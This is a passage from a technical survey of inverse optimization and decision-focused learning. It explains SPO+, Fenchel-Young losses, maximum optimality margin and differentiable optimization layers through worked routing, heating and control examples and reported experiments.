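2. The gap gives G‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖ ≤ r\* · (xₜ − x̂ₜ), which is at most the round's linearized regret because the suboptimality loss is not negative. If no round's linearized regret exceeds M, squaring gives G²‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖² ≤ M times that round's linearized regret.

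Summing the second inequality over all rounds and substituting the result into the first gives S ≤ (C/G)√(MS), and hence S ≤ C²M/G². The total stays bounded however many rounds there are, and the algorithm doesn't take G as an input.

The assumption holds, for example, when the decisions and the true objective consist of whole numbers, the feasible sets are bounded and the best decision is always unique. It is less plausible for a traveller whose tolls vary continuously, since the two routes will eventually cost almost the same. The bound also grows as the traveller becomes nearly indifferent between the routes. Lowering the true weight from 0.8 to 0.51 reduces the gap by a factor of 30 and makes the bound 900 times larger, although each wrong recommendation then costs only 0.04.

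Other results don't need the gap assumption. Sakaue and colleagues report that Besbes and others bounded the total estimate loss by a multiple of n⁴ ln T, and that a later paper of their own bounded the sum of both losses by a multiple of n ln T.

### Testing a squared-norm loss on noisy decisions

*A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* adds τ times a strongly convex regularizer to the forward problem and minimizes the average Fenchel-Young loss by stochastic gradient descent. Each step solves the regularized problem for a small batch of observations and corrects the parameters by the difference between predicted and observed decisions. Unlike the suboptimality loss, the Fenchel-Young loss has a bound on the error in decisions when the noise averages to zero.

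The experiments used half the squared norm, usually with τ = 0.1. Two of the five synthetic problems had ten decisions, each with a cost equal to a hidden parameter of 0.5 plus an observed signal between −1 and 1. The decisions lay between −1 and 1 in the box problem, while in the budget problem they were non-negative and added up to at most 3. The researchers added standard normal noise to the decisions, to the costs or to neither, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table shows results with 1,000 observations. Parameter error is the sum of the ten absolute errors, so an estimate of all zeros has an error of 5.

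| Problem and noise | Parameter error, Fenchel-Young | Parameter error, suboptimality | Regret, Fenchel-Young | Regret, suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, none | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Budget, in decisions | 0.38 | 4.56 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Budget, in costs | 0.22 | 1.81 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Box, none | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Box, in decisions | 0.26 | 1.77 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Box, in costs | 1.69 | 2.01 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

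The Fenchel-Young loss did slightly worse without noise and much better with noisy decisions, but the regularizer may not explain all of the improvement. In the box problem, results were about the same for any τ from 0 to 0.5, and at τ = 0 the loss is the suboptimality loss. Some of the difference may come from squaring, since the suboptimality baseline minimized squared losses, at least in the problem where the paper writes it out.

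The last row is more worrying, because the parameter error was already 1.83 with only 50 observations. More data barely helped because, at the minimum, the average predicted decision must equal the average observed one. In the box problem, the average prediction for a moderate estimate is minus that estimate. Noise in the costs moves the average observed decision to −0.33, although the true parameter is 0.5, so each estimate settles near 0.33 and the ten errors add up to about 1.7.

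The paper also tests the method on Uber's records of average travel times in downtown Los Angeles in 2018 and 2019, covering 45 districts and 93 links between them. The task was to learn link costs from 12 features, such as visibility and time of day, given only the best route across the area for each record. The researchers computed these routes from the recorded times, not from drivers' choices. They trained on 60 per cent of the records and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

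| Method, with two years of data | Extra travel time over the best route | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fenchel-Young loss | 0.84% | 11 s |
| Maximum optimality margin | 3.26% | 1,218 s |
| Violation of the optimality conditions | 12.40% | 281 s |
| Smoothing the decisions first | 29.28% | 839 s |
| Suboptimality loss | 30.41% | 256 s |

An extra travel time below 1 per cent is a good result for a method trained without travel times. The comparison with the suboptimality loss is less informative, because its solver sometimes failed and the researchers then used all-zero costs, which amounts to picking a route at random. It is also unclear how much smoothing took place. The paper describes the routes in the regularized problem as zero-one vectors, without mixtures. The squared norm of such a vector is the number of links in the route, so the regularizer would only add 0.05 per link.

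### Choosing the regularizer and the feasible set

The common formula does not determine which regularizer is right. Suppose again that the traveller takes A on eight of ten trips. With τ = 1, entropy gives w = 0.85 and the squared norm gives w = 0.65, and both reproduce the 80 per cent exactly. If the toll on A rises to 5, the entropy model predicts A for 75 per cent of trips and the squared-norm model predicts it for 45 per cent.

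Varied data can make the choice of regularizer less important. If the traveller takes A on 40 per cent of trips at the higher toll and the analyst also estimates τ, both regularizers give w = 0.64. The two observations lie on either side of the toll at which the traveller is indifferent, which largely fixes the weight. The analyst would need to observe choices at more toll levels to distinguish the regularizers. If the analyst knows the distribution of the noise in the costs, they can use perturbed optimizers to build a matching regularizer.

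The formula also takes the feasible set as given, because Ω has to be infinite outside it. Suppose route A was closed on a day when the traveller took B. If the analyst knows this, the suboptimality loss is zero for every w, since B was the only option. Otherwise, the analyst will infer that w is at most 0.5. In an MDP, the transition probabilities determine the feasible set of occupancy measures. Computing the prediction x̂ requires these probabilities or a simulator, and if they are wrong, the fitted reward will absorb some of the error.

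## Choosing the objective by the decisions it leads to

When a dispatcher plans routes from predicted travel times, a prediction error matters only if it changes the route. Predicting 90 minutes for a road that takes 70 does no harm if the best route avoids that road anyway. A smaller error, such as predicting 31 minutes for a road that takes 29, makes the dispatcher choose the slower route if the alternative takes 30.

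The usual approach, predict-then-optimize, fits a model to predict the costs, typically by least squares, and then solves the forward problem with the predicted costs. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) criticizes this kind of training for weighting all errors equally, although a small error can change the decision when two decisions have nearly equal costs. Decision-focused learning keeps both steps but trains the model based on the quality of the resulting decisions.

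### An accurate prediction that picks the slower road

Suppose a valley road takes 50 minutes in any weather. A mountain road takes 30 minutes at snow levels 0, 1 and 2, but 110 minutes at level 3. The dispatcher knows the valley time and predicts the mountain time from the snow level with a straight line, fitted to data from four past days, one at each level.

| Snow level | Actual mountain time | Least-squares line | Flatter line |
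|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 14 | 30 |
| 1 | 30 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 30 | 62 | 46 |
| 3 | 110 | 86 | 54 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 1,920 | 3,456 |
| Total regret | | 20 | 0 |

The least-squares line has the smallest squared error of any straight line, but at level 2 it predicts 62 minutes for the mountain road. The dispatcher therefore sends the driver through the valley, which takes 20 minutes longer. The flatter line is wrong by 56 minutes at level 3, but a dispatcher who uses it picks the faster road every time.

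This conflict arises because no straight line fits the mountain times. If the model could treat heavy snow as a separate case, least squares would fit all four days exactly and lead to optimal decisions. More generally, when total cost is linear in the cost vector, the decision with the lowest expected cost depends only on the average costs, so training on regret can't improve the decisions of a model that already predicts those averages correctly.

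Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example with two roads, one feature and 20 observations. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place. The lines that minimize regret fit the data very poorly but pick the right road for every observation. Any pair of lines that crosses in the right direction between feature values of 0.8 and 0.9 does equally well, so minimizing regret leaves the predictions largely undetermined. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining the two losses if the predictions need to look sensible.

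The same argument applies to choosing which data to collect. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, warns against choosing new observations purely by how uncertain the predictions are. If a road might take from 70 to 120 minutes and the alternative takes 50, measuring the road's travel time more precisely won't change the route.

### Why regret is hard to minimize directly

Training on regret means choosing the model's parameters to minimize the average of

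c\* · x(ĉ) − c\* · x(c\*)

over past days, where c\* is now the recorded cost vector for a day and ĉ is the model's prediction from that day's features. (If several decisions are optimal under ĉ, Elmachtoub and Grigas count the worst of them, so a model gains nothing by predicting zero everywhere.) Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, write this as a bilevel program, an optimization problem that contains another optimization problem for each day.

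Let m be the predicted mountain time at snow level 2. Regret is 0 when m is below 50 and 20 when m is above 50, so it is flat on either side of a jump, as in the two-route problem. The jump makes regret discontinuous. Regret is also not convex, because the regrets at m = 40 and m = 80 average 10, but the regret at their midpoint, m = 60, is 20.

Binary classification is a special case of minimizing regret. If the decision is a number between −1/2 and 1/2 and the true cost is either −1 or +1, regret is 0 when the predicted cost has the right sign and 1 when it has the wrong sign. Minimizing regret is therefore at least as hard as minimizing the number of classification errors, which has no known efficient algorithm in many cases.

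### Deriving SPO+

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace regret with a convex function that is never smaller. For any number α, adding and subtracting αĉ · x(ĉ) leaves regret unchanged:

regret = (c\* − αĉ) · x(ĉ) + αĉ · x(ĉ) − c\* · x(c\*).

Now replace x(ĉ) in the first term with whichever feasible decision makes that term largest. For α ≥ 0, the result is

regret ≤ max over x′ of { c\* · x′ − α(ĉ · x′ − ĉ · x(ĉ)) } − c\* · x(c\*).

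The expression multiplied by α is the predicted cost of x′ minus that of the recommended decision, so α sets the penalty for departing from the recommendation. If the feasible region is a polytope and α is large enough, the maximum occurs at a decision that is optimal under ĉ, and the two sides are equal.

The next step does loosen the bound, because it fixes α at 2 for every day. Multiplying the predictions by a positive number has the same effect on the bound as multiplying α by that number, so a model can partly compensate by predicting larger costs. With α set to 2, the average cost vector is also the best prediction if costs are spread symmetrically around it and some milder conditions hold.

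The bound is still not convex, because it contains 2ĉ · x(ĉ). This is twice the lowest predicted cost, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The last step replaces x(ĉ) with x(c\*), the decision that was truly best. That decision is feasible, so its predicted cost cannot be below the minimum. The result is the SPO+ loss:

max over x′ of (c\* − 2ĉ) · x′ + 2ĉ · x(c\*) − c\* · x(c\*).

It is convex in ĉ because the first term is a maximum of linear functions, the second is linear and the third is constant.

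At snow level 2, SPO+ equals 2m − 80 when m is above 40 and zero otherwise. Over the four days, the least-squares line has a total SPO+ loss of 44 and the flatter line 64, so SPO+ ranks these two lines in the wrong order. However, a steeper line that predicts −40, 0, 40 and 80 minutes has an SPO+ loss of zero and leads to the right road every time. Its squared error is 6,800, and a journey can't take −40 minutes, but the decision depends only on whether the prediction is above or below 50.

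### SPO+ is a structured hinge loss

Collecting the terms of SPO+ differently gives

max over x′ of { 2ĉ · x(c\*) − 2ĉ · x′ + [c\* · x′ − c\* · x(c\*)] }.

This is the structured hinge loss from maximum-margin training. The observed decision is x(c\*), the learned objective is 2ĉ, and the required margin is the expression in square brackets, which is the true regret of choosing x′. When the loss is zero, the model predicts that every alternative is worse than the observed decision by at least half the true difference. At snow level 2, the mountain road is 20 minutes faster, so zero loss requires a predicted lead of at least 10 minutes.

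In structured prediction, researchers usually choose the margin themselves, for example by counting wrong labels. In SPO+, the recorded costs determine the margin. A route that differs from the best one by a single turn requires a large margin if that turn leads into a traffic jam, and a route that shares no road with the best one requires none if it takes equally long.

The margin is linear in x′, so the duality step from maximum-margin training applies here as well. If the feasible decisions satisfy Mx′ ≥ b, the dual constraints are

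Mᵀλ = 2ĉ − c\* and λ ≥ 0.

If the predictions are linear in the features, training becomes a linear program, or a quadratic program with a squared penalty on the parameters. For larger problems, Elmachtoub and Grigas use the subgradient

2(x(c\*) − x(2ĉ − c\*)).

Each correction then requires solving the forward problem with costs 2ĉ − c\*. Subtracting c\* makes truly slow roads look faster during training, so the solver finds the alternative that violates its margin most. Maximum margin planning does the same by adding the required margin to the rewards.

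Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ reduces to the ordinary hinge loss in the binary case above. Caunhye and colleagues omit the factor of 2, which makes the general equivalence easier to see. A linear model can absorb the factor by rescaling its coefficients.

### How far this is an inverse problem

Chan and colleagues write decision-focused learning as an inverse problem in their electronic companion. They look for a rule that turns each day's features into costs, and require each recommended decision to be optimal under the predicted costs. The optimal decision for each past cost vector plays the part of the observed decision. (Their printed loss has the wrong sign, so minimizing it literally would favour the worst decisions.)

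SPO+ without its margin is twice the suboptimality loss. But the margin requires c\*, so an analyst who sees only the traveller's choices between time and toll cannot train with SPO+.

In inverse optimization, the decision is fixed and the analyst searches its inverse-feasible set for an objective, but in regret training the recommended decision is also unknown. The model's prediction must lie in the inverse-feasible set of some decision, and the analyst trains the model to make predictions whose corresponding decisions have low recorded costs.

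SPO+ also doesn't require anyone to have made the "observed" decisions. A solver computes them, as x(c\*), after the costs are known, so they contain no mistakes but use information that the dispatcher lacked in the morning. Suppose that, under one particular forecast, the mountain road takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 160 minutes on the fifth. With hindsight, it is the best road on 80 per cent of days. But it takes 56 minutes on average and the valley road takes 50, so the dispatcher should choose the valley road. Least squares leads to this choice, but SPO+ leads to the mountain road because costs this lopsided violate the symmetry condition.

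### Learning from optimal decisions alone

The method in *Maximum Optimality Margin* (Sun, Liu and Li, 2023) trains on only the features, the constraints and the optimal decisions. Because it doesn't need the cost vectors, it works for both decision-focused learning and inverse optimization.

They write the forward problem as a linear program that minimizes c · x subject to Mx = b and x ≥ 0. At a corner of the feasible region, some variables are positive, called basic, and the rest are zero. Raising a zero variable j by one unit forces the basic variables to adjust so that Mx = b still holds. The resulting change in total cost is the reduced cost of j,

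rⱼ = cⱼ − c_B · M_B⁻¹ Mⱼ,

where c_B contains the costs of the basic variables, M_B their columns of M, and Mⱼ the column of variable j. The corner is optimal exactly when no reduced cost is negative. For a traveller who takes route A, the reduced cost of route B is simply B's cost minus A's.

Let u be the features and let the predicted costs be ĉ = Θu, where Θ is a matrix of parameters. The method asks every reduced cost to be at least 1 and charges for shortfalls:

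minimize (κ/2)‖Θ‖² + (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢⱼ

subject to rᵢⱼ ≥ 1 − βᵢⱼ and βᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every example i and unused variable j.

This is a single quadratic program. In the two-route problem, its loss is the hinge loss with a margin of 1. In larger problems the two losses differ, because the structured hinge loss counts only the alternative that violates the margin most, while this method adds up the shortfalls of all unused variables. Sun and colleagues prove that this total is an upper bound on the suboptimality loss, provided that no feasible decision vector has length greater than 1.

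The derivation assumes that the optimal decision is unique and has as many positive variables as there are constraints. Shortest-path problems generally violate this. A route across a 5 × 5 grid of junctions uses 8 roads, but the flow constraints include 24 independent equations. Sun and colleagues point out that a tiny perturbation makes any linear program satisfy the assumption.

They also argue that a structured support vector machine would be computationally intractable for this task, but they consider a version that predicts the set of basic variables, and the number of possible sets may be exponential. A version that scores the decisions themselves is tractable if its margin is linear, as the duality step for SPO+ shows.

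If some Θ satisfies every optimality condition with a margin of 1, the method predicts the optimal decision for a new case with probability at least 1 − K/√N, where K is at least 28. This condition is weaker than requiring the costs to be linear in the features. The bound is loose, because even with K = 28 it takes 78,400 examples to guarantee 90 per cent accuracy. When no such Θ exists, Sun and colleagues bound the suboptimality loss but not regret, and they conjecture that a bound on regret would require more structure. One obstacle is that the hindsight-optimal decisions can stay the same when the right choice changes. The mountain road takes 160 minutes on one day in five. If it took 60 minutes on those days, the hindsight-optimal decisions would be the same, but the mountain road would become the right choice.

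### The early experiments

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on shortest paths through a 5 × 5 grid with 40 roads and five features. They generated each road's cost by raising a random combination of the features to a power between 1 and 8. The SPO+, least-squares and absolute-error models were all linear, so they matched the data less closely as the power increased. They also tested random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curved relationships. They used 100, 1,000 or 5,000 training examples, with and without noise, and ran 50 simulations for each setting.

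At powers 1 and 2, the three linear methods had similar regret, and least squares was slightly better when the costs were noisy. At higher powers, SPO+ generally did best. Random forests caught up with SPO+ at 5,000 examples, which suggests that a flexible model trained in the ordinary way can be an alternative to regret training when data are plentiful.

The pattern was similar in a portfolio problem with 50 assets and a limit on risk, although the linear model had to be more wrong before SPO+ had an advantage. Both experiments used synthetic data, and the researchers controlled how wrong the linear model was. The results therefore show when SPO+ helps, but not how often real problems meet those conditions.

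Sun and colleagues repeated the shortest-path test without noise at powers 1, 2, 4 and 6, with 1,000 training examples and 30 trials. Linear regression did best at power 1, where the true relationship was exactly linear. Their maximum optimality margin method was slightly ahead at power 2 and clearly ahead at powers 4 and 6, even though SPO+ and the regression methods had access to the cost vectors. Their explanation is that high powers give a few roads extremely high costs, and least squares gives a lot of weight to predicting those costs accurately even though good routes avoid those roads. The absence of noise probably also helped their method, because it made the best decision in hindsight the same as the best decision given the features.

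In another test, Sun and colleagues multiplied all of a day's costs by a common factor whenever one feature was high. This doesn't change the best route, but it distorted linear regression. SPO+ and the maximum optimality margin remained stable, which they explain by saying that both methods focus only on optimal decisions. That is true of the maximum optimality margin, but the margins in SPO+ grow with the costs, so the explanation for SPO+ must be more complicated.

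### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests also find that low prediction error and low regret do not always occur together. *PolyStepOR* (2026) uses knapsack problems, in which the decision maker selects items subject to a capacity limit. The model predicts the capacity or the items' weights instead of costs, so a selection can be infeasible, and regret includes the penalty for correcting it. The comparison covers 15 runs at several penalty levels and includes squared-error training and SFGE, an earlier decision-focused method.

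| Unknown quantity | Lowest average regret | Result for squared-error training |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | PolyStepOR at every penalty level | Lowest prediction error and fewest infeasible selections, but higher regret |
| Weights | SFGE at every penalty level | Higher regret than PolyStepOR |

With unknown capacity, PolyStepOR's regret rose from 0.30 to 0.48 across the penalty levels, while SFGE's rose from 0.36 to 0.82. With unknown weights, between 90 and 99 per cent of the initial selections were infeasible under every method, so the results depend heavily on how the corrections work. Both tests provide little evidence about SPO+, which predicts costs and takes the constraints as known.

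*Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming* (2026) does have unknown item values, the equivalent of unknown costs. On knapsack problems from PyEPO, a shared software framework for such tests, neural networks trained with the paper's Fenchel-Young losses had lower regret than those trained with four established decision-focused methods. But those four include neither SPO+ nor ordinary squared-error training, so the result compares decision-focused methods with each other and does not show that any of them is worth the extra effort.

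*Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) tests models that update after each decision. In simulations, its methods did better than online versions of ordinary squared-error training and of Elmachtoub and Grigas's approach, whether or not conditions changed over time. Caunhye and colleagues report an improvement over standard SPO training in a network flow problem where the features may be corrupted when the decision is made.

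Experimental designs are still close to the original ones. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026), for instance, trains linear predictors for knapsack, shortest-path and portfolio problems over 20 trials. Linear predictors are easy to compare, but regret training also has the most to gain with them if the true relationship is curved. In all of these recent comparisons, the researchers were testing their own methods, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences in the rankings.

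*End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that training on decisions is valuable when more accurate predictions don't reliably lead to better decisions. The dispatcher's records contain cost vectors, so the dispatcher can check for this by training one model with least squares and another with SPO+, then comparing their regret on past days left out of both models' training data.

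## Learning objectives by differentiating through an optimization problem

The most direct way to fit an objective is to compute the decision it recommends and adjust it until that decision matches the observed one. SPO+ and the Fenchel-Young losses replace this comparison with a convex substitute. Another group of methods keeps the comparison and minimizes a loss such as

L = ½‖x̂ − x‖²,

where x̂ is the recommended decision and x the observed one.

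These methods treat the solver as a layer of a neural network. A network is a chain of layers, each of which turns input numbers into output numbers. Training works backwards through the chain, using the derivatives of each layer's output to compute how every parameter affects the loss. Earlier layers can predict the costs from features, and the solver turns those costs into a decision x̂. To train the earlier layers, a method must also supply the derivative of x̂ with respect to the costs.

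There are two ways to compute the derivative of an optimization problem's solution with respect to the parameters of its objective. Unrolling records every step of the solver and differentiates each one in turn. Implicit differentiation uses only the conditions that the final solution satisfies, so it works with any solver.

### Differentiating the optimality conditions

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, derive the implicit gradient for quadratic programs. In the notation used so far, the forward problem is

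minimize ½ x · Qx + c · x subject to Mx ≥ b.

At the solution, some λ ≥ 0 satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions:

Qx + c − Mᵀλ = 0

λᵢ (Mx − b)ᵢ = 0 for every constraint i.

With Q = 0, these are the dual feasibility and complementary slackness conditions of a linear program. Now change c by a small amount dc. The solution and the multipliers must change so that the conditions still hold, which gives

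Q dx − Mᵀ dλ = −dc

λᵢ (M dx)ᵢ + (Mx − b)ᵢ dλᵢ = 0.

This is a linear system in dx and dλ. If its matrix is invertible, then by the implicit function theorem the solution is locally a differentiable function of c, and solving the system gives the derivative. Changes in Q, M and b only add terms to the right-hand sides, so the same system also gives gradients for the constraints.

Training needs only the product of the derivative matrix with x̂ − x, which takes one solve with the transposed system. Amos and Kolter's interior-point solver has already factorized essentially this system's matrix in the forward solve, so computing the gradient takes almost no extra time. The forward solve takes most of the time. Its running time grows with the cube of the problem's size, and in 2017 they put the practical limit at about 1,000 dimensions. For a batch of 128 problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints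 each, their solver took 0.18 seconds on a graphics processor, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 4.7 seconds on a four-core processor.

*Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) extended implicit differentiation to a large class of convex problems. Users write the problem in ordinary mathematical form, and the software converts it to a standard form, solves it and differentiates the result. On a sparse quadratic program with 1,024 variables, the software was about five times as fast as Amos and Kolter's solver, which cannot exploit sparsity.

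### A quadratic program by hand

Suppose a household wants v hours of heating a day, but a rule limits it to 3. It chooses x to

minimize ½x² − vx subject to x ≤ 3.

The KKT conditions are x − v + λ = 0 and λ(3 − x) = 0. Differentiating them gives

dx + dλ = dv

(3 − x) dλ − λ dx = 0.

If the current estimate is v = 2, the constraint is slack, with x̂ = 2 and λ = 0. The second equation then gives dλ = 0, so dx/dv = 1. If the household actually used 2.5 hours, the gradient of the loss is (2 − 2.5) × 1 = −0.5, and one gradient step of size 1 raises v to 2.5, the correct value.

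If the current estimate is v = 5, the constraint binds, with x̂ = 3 and λ = 2. The second equation becomes −2 dx = 0, so dx/dv = 0. The prediction is again wrong by half an hour, but the gradient is zero, so training stops at v = 5.

At v = 5, a small change in v does not affect the decision, so the zero gradient is correct. The problem is the shape of the loss, which falls to zero at v = 2.5, rises to 0.125 at v = 3 and stays flat beyond that. The suboptimality loss has no such plateau. Its slope at v = 5 is x̂ − x = 0.5, and gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches v = 2.5 in five steps.

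At v = 3, the limit binds but λ is zero, so the second equation becomes 0 = 0 and the derivative doesn't exist. In such cases, Agrawal and colleagues use a least-squares solution of their linear system, which they call a heuristic. For the two equations here, the shortest least-squares solution gives a slope of 0.5, halfway between the slopes on either side. Amos and Kolter prove that points without a derivative are rare (they have measure zero) if Q is positive definite and the equality constraints are independent.

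### Why linear programs give no gradient

In a linear program, the plateau covers almost all parameter values. The solution is normally at a corner where as many independent constraints bind as there are variables, all with positive multipliers. The differentiated conditions then require M dx = 0 for all these constraints, so dx = 0. For example, the traveller's predicted route is B for every w below 0.5 and A for every w above it. Tan, Delong and Terekhov (2018), in *Deep Inverse Optimization*, point out that implicit differentiation therefore cannot learn the costs of a linear program from squared error.

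Three remedies replace the zero gradient with something more useful, and each introduces its own bias.

**Quadratic smoothing** adds (τ/2)‖x‖² to the forward problem, which turns the linear program into a quadratic one. If the traveller can split trips between the routes, the share on A becomes ½ + (4w − 2)/(2τ), cut off at 0 and 1. The gradient is non-zero only when the solution mixes the two routes, so w has to lie within τ/4 of 0.5. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* proves that the smoothed decision approaches the original one as τ falls to zero, but that the bound on how fast it can change grows in proportion to 1/τ. The choice of τ also affects the estimate of w. If the traveller takes A on 80 per cent of trips, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 changes the estimate from 0.65 to 0.515.

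**Perturbed optimizers.** Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, add random noise εZ to the objective, solve the problem repeatedly and average the decisions. Written with scores r to be maximized, the average is

x̂_ε(r) = E[x(r + εZ)].

This is an integral of the solver's output against the density of r + εZ. Changing r shifts the density, so the derivative can act on the smooth density instead of the solver. For standard normal noise, the result is

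dx̂_ε/dr = E[x(r + εZ) Zᵀ]/ε.

An analyst can estimate both expectations by sampling, without access to the solver's internals. The perturbation introduces bias because the average decision is generally a mixture of decisions, and its value under the unperturbed objective falls short of the best by up to a constant times ε.

Berthet and colleagues stress that the derivative is never zero, but it can still be too small to use. At w = 0 with ε = 0.1, the derivative of the traveller's share on A with respect to w is below 10⁻⁴⁰. But the perturbed average also solves a regularized forward problem, so it has its own Fenchel-Young loss. The gradient of this loss with respect to the scores is x̂_ε − x, which stays large as long as the prediction is wrong. *PyEPO* (2022), which describes a software library for these methods, notes that this loss also avoids calculating the derivative matrix, which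 is inefficient.

**Black-box interpolation.** Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, leave the prediction exact and change only the gradient. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the decision, and choose a step h > 0. The method solves the problem a second time with costs c + hg and returns

(x(c + hg) − x(c))/h.

For squared error, g is x̂ − x, so the second solve uses an objective that penalizes the predicted decision and rewards the observed one. If the second solve returns the observed decision, the estimated gradient is the gradient of the suboptimality loss divided by h.

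The method approximates the loss linearly, then returns the exact gradient of a continuous function that interpolates between the loss's steps. A larger h spreads the interpolation over a larger region and makes it less faithful to the original loss. As h tends to zero, the method returns the correct but useless zero gradient. Vlastelica and colleagues set h to about 10 to 20.

The table compares the methods for a traveller who takes A, with squared error on the route shares and τ, ε and h all set to 1. The noise is normal and independent across routes. A negative gradient increases w, which is the correct direction.

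| Method | Predicted share on A at w = 0.3 | Gradient in w at w = 0.3 | Gradient in w at w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic smoothing | 0.10 | −3.60 | 0 |
| Perturbed optimizer | 0.29 | −1.37 | −1.04 |
| Black-box interpolation | 0 | −4.00 | −4.00 |

Vlastelica and colleagues tested their method on images of maps from the computer game Warcraft II. They trained on 10,000 maps, each labelled with the lowest-cost path across it, on grids from 12 × 12 to 30 × 30. They gave the network the image and the path but not the cost of each terrain type, so this is an inverse problem with a neural network as the cost function. All their models, including ones for matching and travelling-salesman problems, trained in under two hours on one machine.

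Perturbed optimizers are still used for problems with integer decisions. *Decision-Focused Learning for Multistage Stochastic Programs* (2026) applies them to scheduling repairs on a power network. Computing a regularized decision exactly would require optimizing over all mixtures of feasible schedules, which is hard, whereas the perturbed version only requires solving the ordinary scheduling problem with noisy objectives.

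### Learning the constraints as well as the costs

Tan and colleagues unrolled an interior-point solver in their 2018 paper. This kind of solver uses a penalty to keep the solution away from the boundary of the feasible region, and weakens the penalty as it approaches the answer. Stopping early leaves some of the penalty in place, which smooths the solution. In the two-route problem with w = 0.3, a logarithmic penalty gives route A a share of 0.40 when the costs and the penalty have equal weight, 0.11 when the costs have ten times the weight, and 0.01 when they have a hundred times the weight. The share therefore responds to w even though the exact solution does not.

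One test used 50 random linear programs in each of six sizes, with 2 or 10 variables and between 4 and 80 constraints. Given one optimal decision, the method had to find a cost vector that explained it. The final error was below 0.0001 in every case, although this was the best of 20 runs with different settings. The task is also easy, since linear programming already solves it. In a harder test, the costs and constraints depended on an observed signal and six unknown weights. With 10 variables and 36 constraints, the method reduced the error substantially but usually did not bring it to zero, even though each weight started within 0.2 of its true value.

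Learning constraints creates a new way to fit the data without explaining it. The learned feasible region can exclude an observed decision that has the same objective value as the predicted one, so the difference in objective values is zero even though the observed decision is infeasible. In *Learning Linear Programs from Optimal Decisions*, Tan, Terekhov and Delong (2020) therefore require every observed decision to be feasible under the learned constraints. They minimize the absolute difference between the objective values of the observed and predicted decisions under the learned costs, which is the suboptimality loss when the observed decisions are feasible. Even in a linear program, this loss has a useful gradient for the costs because they appear in it directly, and the gradients for the constraints come from the dual variables.

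One study compared three ways of computing the gradient (unrolling, implicit differentiation and a direct formula) with two methods that use no gradients. One task used 100 random instances, each with 10 variables, 80 constraints, six unknown weights and 20 observations.

| Method | Instances with zero training loss |
|---|---|
| Gradient methods | 60–75% |
| COBYLA, a standard gradient-free optimizer | 25% |
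| Random search | Failed |

When all 890 coefficients were unknown, the gradient methods consistently reached zero training loss and the other two made no progress. The gradient methods also did better at learning the costs and capacities of a road network whose costs varied with the time of day, road length and tolls.

But zero training loss did not always lead to good predictions. In one example, the learned program reproduced both training decisions perfectly but was badly wrong under other conditions. Decisions in a linear program jump as conditions change, and many programs can fit the same training data but have jumps in different places. Tan and colleagues suggest that observations on either side of a jump are especially valuable, like the traveller's two trips. They leave noisy decisions to future work, so the success rates apply only to noise-free data.

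The data can also be ambiguous in a way that more computing power cannot fix. If the household always heats for exactly 3 hours, it may want 3 hours, or it may want 5 and face a limit of 3. An analyst who knows the limit can at least conclude that v is 3 or more. One who must also learn the limit can't tell which explanation is right, and the two lead to different forecasts for a higher limit.

### Imitating a controller

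Model predictive control plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again from the new state. Each plan is the solution to an optimization problem whose constraints describe how actions change the state, so implicit differentiation applies. Amos and others used it in 2018 to learn a controller's costs and dynamics by imitating an expert's actions.

In a one-step version, a vehicle is s metres from its target and moves by a to minimize

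w(s + a)² + (1 − w)a².

The first term penalizes the remaining distance and the second penalizes effort. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = −ws. Suppose the expert moves by −1.5 when s = 2. The current estimate, w = 0.5, predicts a move of −1. The gradient of half the squared error with respect to w is (−1 + 1.5) × (−2) = −1, so training raises w towards the correct value, 0.75.

If the effect of an action is also unknown, the expert's actions no longer determine w. Suppose each unit of a moves the vehicle by only half a metre. A weight of about 0.71 then also produces a = −0.75s, so the two controllers act identically in every state. Matching the actions is enough to imitate the expert under the same conditions, but recovering the objective requires separate evidence about the dynamics, such as records of where the vehicle went after each action.

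Agrawal and colleagues also trained a controller through an optimization layer, but they minimized its simulated cost instead of its distance from an expert. Training started from the best controller for the problem without limits on the actions and reduced the average cost by about 40 per cent. The example was small, with two state variables and three controls.

### When a convex loss is the better choice

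Optimization layers can learn constraints and nonlinear objectives with almost any loss, but their training problem is generally not convex, so the result can depend heavily on the starting point. Amos and Kolter trained a layer to remove noise from signals, starting either from a random matrix or from the matrix used in a standard denoising method. The test error was 53.3 from the random start and 14.4 from the standard matrix, compared with 16.5 for the standard method without training.

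Training with a convex loss also usually requires solving a forward problem at every step. The main difference is that a Fenchel-Young gradient requires only the predicted decision, while a layer trained on squared error also requires the derivative of that decision. Avoiding derivatives altogether is rarely practical. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* describes how Aswani and others minimized squared decision error by trying every point on a grid of parameter values, but a grid with ten values for each of ten parameters has ten billion points.

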